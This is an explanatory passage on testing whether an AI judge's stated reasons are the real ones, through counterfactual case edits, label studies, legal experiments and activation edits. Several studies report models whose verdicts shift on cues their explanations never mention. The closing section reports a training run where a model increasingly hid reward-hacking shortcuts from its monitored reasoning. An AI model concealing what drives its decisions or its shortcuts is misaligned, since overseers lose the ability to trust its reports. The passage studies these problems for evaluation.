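
### Three tests on the hidden job cut

Suppose a judge condemns the manager who hides the job cut. Its stated reason is that the hidden fact bears on a decision the employee is entitled to make, and it doesn't mention the setting. The developer can remove the stated feature, change an unstated one such as the setting, or edit the feature list the judge wrote before its verdict.

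| Test | New version | Result if the stated reason drove the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the stated feature | The employee has taken a job elsewhere, and the bank approved the mortgage on the new salary | The verdict changes to "acceptable" |
| Change an unstated feature | The office belongs to a hospital | The verdict stays "wrong" |
| Edit the written list | The facts stay the same, but the list now says that no decision depends on the hidden fact | The verdict changes, or the judge points out the mistake |

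Removing a feature can take a larger edit than expected. Even with the mortgage deleted, news of the job cut would still bear on a decision, because an employee who knew about it could start looking for other work. A judge that still condemned the manager would therefore be applying its stated reason correctly.

The verdict might also change because the new job spares the employee most of the harm, so a judge that condemns any concealment causing serious harm would pass the test too. To tell these explanations apart, the developer could have the manager hide an office move from an employee who is about to buy a year's parking near the old building. This employee's decision depends on the news, but the employee has much less to lose.

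If one verdict stays the same when the developer moves the office into a hospital, that is weak evidence that the setting doesn't matter, because the case may be too clear for the setting to change the verdict. Using close cases and running each version many times makes an effect easier to detect. If the judge condemns the manager in 30 of 50 runs of the original version and 45 of 50 runs of the hospital version, the setting affects the verdict, even though "wrong" is the more common verdict in both.

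This test requires the judge to list the case's features before giving its verdict. The developer stops the judge after the list, changes an entry, and has it continue. If the judge still calls the manager's conduct "wrong" when the edited list supports "acceptable", it may have ignored the list, or it may have reread the facts and detected the error. The written record explains that verdict only if the judge points out the error.

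#### Two reasons that are each enough

A judge can fail the removal test even if its stated reason was a real one. Suppose the employee had asked whether the job was safe, and the manager had lied. The judge condemns the manager and cites the employee's decision. These are its verdicts on four versions of the case:

| A decision depends on the hidden fact? | Manager lied? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
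| yes | yes | wrong |
| no | yes | wrong |
| yes | no | wrong |
| no | no | acceptable |

The developer starts with the top row and removes the employee's decision. The verdict stays "wrong" because of the lie, so the stated reason appears to have had no effect. But when the case has no lie, the verdict is "wrong" with the decision and "acceptable" without it. The reason the judge gave was therefore enough for its verdict, though its explanation was incomplete, as in the denials with several sufficient reasons.

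Before concluding that a stated reason is false, the developer should therefore ask the judge for every reason it considers sufficient. A basic check of k reasons needs k + 1 versions of the case, one with each reason alone and one with none. Testing all combinations would need 2<sup>k</sup> versions. The check still depends on the judge or the developer having thought of the lie.

### Labels that change verdicts without appearing in the reasons

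*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested unstated features by attaching invented labels to texts. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to choose the better of two responses and briefly explain why. The models judged 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of everyday explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. After each pair, the researchers added a sentence stating, for example, that one text dated from 2025 and the other from 1950. They then swapped the labels and left everything else the same.

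They measured two things. The *verdict shift rate* compares how often the judge picks the first response under the two arrangements:

> verdict shift rate = share choosing response 1 when it has label A − share choosing response 1 when it has label B

The *cue acknowledgment rate* is the share of explanations that mention the label. GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer in 72% of pairs when its label said 2025 and in 42% when it said 1950, a shift of 30 percentage points. At least 30 of the 100 verdicts must have changed, and possibly more, since changes in opposite directions cancel out. (The paper describes the measure as the share of verdicts that flip, but the published figures are these net differences.)

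Gemini shifted by 16 points on the same answers. On the stories, the date moved GPT-4o by 16 points and Gemini by 4, and Gemini's shift is too small to mean much with 100 pairs. Labels attributing the story to a human or a language model moved GPT-4o by 16 points and Gemini by 22. Neither model mentioned a label in any explanation.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, repeated the experiment in February 2026 with six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table gives results for the stories. The first number in each cell is the shift, in percentage points, towards the text labelled as new, human or by an educated author. The second is the percentage of explanations that mention the label.

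| Judge | New or old | Human or language model | Educated or uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 / 0 | 16 / 0 | 8 / 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 / 1 | 7 / 0 | 19 / 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 / 0 | 45 / 1.5 | 35 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 / 5 | 25 / 0 | 74 / 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 / 0 | 25 / 0 | 65 / 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 46 / 5.5 |

Claude 3 Haiku's result for dates is the most extreme. Swapping the date labels changed at least 71 of its 100 verdicts, and none of its 200 explanations mentioned a date. The author's age also moved verdicts, by 29 points for Claude and 20 for Qwen, and no explanation acknowledged it. Gender had little effect on any judge, and no explanation mentioned it.

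The judges mentioned the labels more often when explaining their verdicts on the factual answers than on the stories. For the answers, Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of its explanations and Qwen in 57%, and they shifted by 37 and 32 points. The other four never mentioned it, although GPT-4o and Llama shifted by 30 and 37 points. Across all labels and judges, the average shift was about 18 points for the answers and 23 for the stories, while the average acknowledgment rate was 10% for the answers and 2% for the stories.

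A judge could defend using some of these labels. For example, an explanation of a scientific topic written in 1950 may well be out of date. But if a label affected the verdict for a good reason, the judge could have said so.

Mentioning a label doesn't show that it affected the verdict, either. On the factual answers, 46% of Qwen's explanations and 25% of Gemma's mentioned the author's ethnicity, but their net shifts were −3 points and zero. A judge that ignores a label has no reason to mention it, so a low acknowledgment rate is a problem only when the label changes verdicts. Neither paper reports a more direct measure, the share of changed verdicts whose explanations mention the label.

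The instructions may have made omissions more likely. They called for a brief explanation of why the chosen response was better, which invites one or two remarks about quality. The verdict also came before the explanation in the output, so the researchers had no earlier feature list to edit. A judge that has to list everything that could count might mention the labels more often. The judges are also models from 2024 and 2025, and the rates could be quite different for current models.

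The refund audit by Yao and colleagues showed that when a prompt includes precedents, the recorded verdict on a near-copy of the case can act like one of these labels.

### Precedent and sympathy in a war crimes appeal

Labels on short texts are a long way from a judge reasoning about precedents. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, came closer by giving GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had designed it for an earlier experiment with 31 US federal judges, which they later repeated with law students. A military commander had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the appeal turned on whether he had to have directed his help specifically at the crimes. The researchers changed two features:

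- The precedent said either that this specific direction was unnecessary, which supported the conviction, or that it was required, which supported reversing it.
- The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

Posner and Saran ran each of the four combinations 25 times and asked for a decision and a one-paragraph rationale. They treat sympathy for the defendant as legally irrelevant, although they note that a judge might take remorse as evidence about the defendant's state of mind.

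GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when the precedent supported it, and about 22 percentage points less often when the precedent opposed it. The defendant's character made no significant difference. GPT-4o's rationales cited precedent 99% of the time and never cited sympathy. This is consistent with its decisions but doesn't show how much weight it gave precedent.

The human judges wrote similar rationales but decided differently. They cited precedent in 61% of cases and never mentioned sympathy. Yet they upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction 35 percentage points more often than the sympathetic one's, and the precedent had no significant effect on their decisions. A reader could not have told from the rationales which group had followed the precedent.

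#### The same model under other instructions

When Posner and Saran then changed GPT-4o's instructions, its rationales matched its decisions less well. In one version, they told it that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. Sympathy still had no significant effect, and the rationales often mentioned the defendant's good conduct only to dismiss it. The effect of precedent disappeared, although 89% of the rationales still cited precedent.

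In another version, GPT-4o played a legal scholar assessing whether the trial court had been right. Precedent had a stronger effect than in the original experiment, and sympathy also had a significant effect. Posner and Saran say that this made GPT-4o more like the human judges, but they also describe it as agreeing more often with the *sympathetic* defendant's conviction, the opposite of what the human judges did. Whichever direction is correct, sympathy affected the decisions, and no rationale mentioned it.

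| Who decided | What moved the decisions | What the rationales cited |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | sympathy | precedent in 61%, sympathy never |
| GPT-4o as a judge | precedent | precedent in 99%, sympathy never |
| GPT-4o, told to consider sympathy | neither, significantly | precedent in 89%, sympathy often dismissed |
| GPT-4o as a legal scholar | precedent and sympathy | sympathy never |

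A test with 100 decisions can miss a small effect, so finding none doesn't rule one out. Still, the scholar version shows that checking a judge's reasons under one prompt isn't enough, and a developer who rewords the judge's role has to run the tests again.

#### Later models

Posner and Saran also gave the appeal to six other models, at two randomness settings each. Precedent moved the decisions in the expected direction in 11 of these 12 runs. The exception was GPT-4.1 at the lower setting, which tended to decide against the precedent.

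Sympathy affected the decisions in four of the 12 runs, twice for Llama 4 Scout and once each for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini was harsher on the sympathetic defendant. In all four runs, the model received the full trial judgment and precedent instead of summaries. Posner and Saran suggest that summarizing may have removed the sympathy cues, but by their own account those cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. The comparison covers only the models' decisions, not whether their rationales mentioned this influence.

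### GPT-5 and the car accident

A second experiment shows more clearly how a newer model behaves. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a dispute that 61 US federal judges had already decided. A passenger injured in a car accident had $750,000 in damages for pain, scarring and similar harm. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. The judge had to decide which state's law applied.

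Which state's law applied depended on where the case was heard. Wyoming applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a more flexible standard, which the researchers treated as pointing to the law of the state where both people lived. They varied the court's state, the place of the accident, and whether the driver or the passenger was more sympathetic, and ran each of the eight combinations 25 times.

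GPT-5 chose the law that the experiment counted as correct in all 200 runs, compared with 52% of the human judges. Its decision changed whenever moving the court or the accident changed the correct answer, and never when the only change was which party was sympathetic. Its opinions generally cited legal grounds and did not discuss the people's characters. One sample opinion cites South Dakota's standard and the couple's shared home state. On the features the experiment varied, GPT-5 therefore behaved like a judge whose stated legal reasons are the real reasons for the decision.

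The design can't confirm every reason in that opinion. The two people always lived in the state where the accident had not happened, so GPT-5 would have reached the same answers in South Dakota whether it chose that state because they lived there or because the accident happened elsewhere. A faithful-looking result in such a clear case is also weak evidence about closer cases, where sympathy could have more influence. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard allows only one answer.

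GPT-4.1 chose the correct law in every South Dakota case and in no Wyoming case, apparently because it always applied the law of the shared home state. If the experiment had included only South Dakota, GPT-4.1 would have seemed to follow that state's standard perfectly. Changing the court showed that the governing law had no effect on its choice.

GPT-4o followed the law in 90% of cases, but like the human judges, it tended to avoid the damages cap. The judges applied the cap in 31% of their decisions, although the law required it in 46%. Posner and Saran suspect that many of them found it unjust to limit a badly injured person's compensation. Most of the judges' opinions don't mention what the cap would cost the injured person, so this concern may be another influence that the written reasons left out. Of the other models, Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in 100% of cases, as GPT-5 did, and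 none showed an effect of sympathy.

Posner and Saran discuss a warning by George Gui and Olivier Toubia that changing one detail can alter a language model's other assumptions, because the model fills in missing context. An AI judge told that the job cut is at a hospital, for instance, might assume that patients' safety is at stake. A developer could address this by stating in both versions that the decision affects no patients. Following Gui and Toubia's advice, Posner and Saran told GPT-5 in a further run that it was part of an experiment and explicitly instructed it to consider sympathy. It still followed the law every time.

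### Editing the judge's internal activity

With an open model, researchers can also keep the case unchanged and edit the model's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute as it runs. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) did this in *Opening LLM Judges* with 41 judges that choose the better of two responses. They copied activations from a run on a changed input into a run on the original and checked whether the verdict flipped.

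In the typical judge, such a copy first flipped the verdict reliably 58% of the way through the network. The researchers couldn't read the coming verdict directly from the activations until about 91% of the way through. These positions are approximate because the researchers tested ten depths on a small number of items. When judges scored a single response against a rubric, the verdict formed later, 90–100% of the way through.

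Flipping a verdict this way shows where the model holds information that can settle it, but not which feature of the case was responsible. The copied activations may contain the setting, the stakes and a partly formed verdict all at once. More selective edits are more informative:

- Disabling a few *attention heads*, the parts of a model that move information between words, reduced the judges' bias towards a response's position by 33–54%. Disabling random heads reduced it by about 3%.
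- Removing a pattern of activity associated with length changed the measured length bias from 0.41 to −0.11. Agreement with human labels stayed the same, so removing the bias did not by itself make the judges more accurate.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also found that judges can contain useful information that their verdicts don't reflect. On a benchmark where the worse answer looks better on the surface, the verdicts of 50 judges matched the human labels 45.6% of the time on average. A small classifier trained on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%, or 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface properties.

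The researchers separate three claims about such information: a classifier can read it, editing the activations changes the verdict, and the judge used it to decide. They present evidence for the first two but leave open whether the judges used the human preference signal. Estimates made without editing can also mislead. A common method for calculating each component's contribution to the output correlated only weakly (0.31) with the effect of disabling that component.

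#### Legal factors inside small models

To test a stated reason in this way, a developer would have to find the model's internal representation of the deciding feature. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) looked for 26 factors from trade secret disputes, such as whether the defendant bribed an employee. These are features in Horty's sense, each favouring one side. The researchers had a language model write nearly 7,000 short passages containing a factor and about 900 without any, then trained simple classifiers to detect each factor from the activations of three small models.

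Classifiers detected all 26 factors almost perfectly in every model, scoring at least 0.998 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the passages did nearly as well, so the models may have represented familiar wording instead of the legal idea.

The researchers then broke the activations down into thousands of simpler signals and found that one signal was often enough to detect a factor. In the smallest model, the same signal was best at detecting both "the information could be reverse-engineered" and "the defendant reverse-engineered it", which a lawyer would treat as different facts. The signal may respond to the topic of reverse engineering, much as a judge might respond to the word "hospital".

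Zhang and Ashley did not test whether the models use any of these signals. They leave it to future work to strengthen or suppress a signal and see whether the output changes. For the job cut, that would mean suppressing the signal for "a decision depends on this" and checking whether the judge stops condemning the manager. The signal would first have to respond to the right cases, not just to words like "mortgage" and "sign".

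### What happened when a penalty reached written reasoning

An accident at Google suggests that it is risky to fix a judge's incomplete reasons by training it to write better ones. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a high reward without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

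The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the beginning of training to 36.4% by the end. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

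In a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This supports Google's conclusion that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model.

The model in that run solved tasks instead of judging cases, and the training punished certain statements, whereas a developer might reward good ones. But an AI judge could learn something similar. If the reward depends on citing the deciding feature and never mentioning the hospital, the judge can earn it by changing what it writes while still condemning the farewell party because of the setting. The developer would then lose the honest mention of the hospital that had revealed the problem.

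A safer approach may be to reward the judge for correct verdicts on pairs of edited cases, such as the same harmless secret inside and outside a hospital, but not for its written reasons. A judge that relies on the setting would get one case in each pair wrong, whatever reason it gave. Its reasons could still change during training, so the developer would have to repeat the tests on new cases afterwards.
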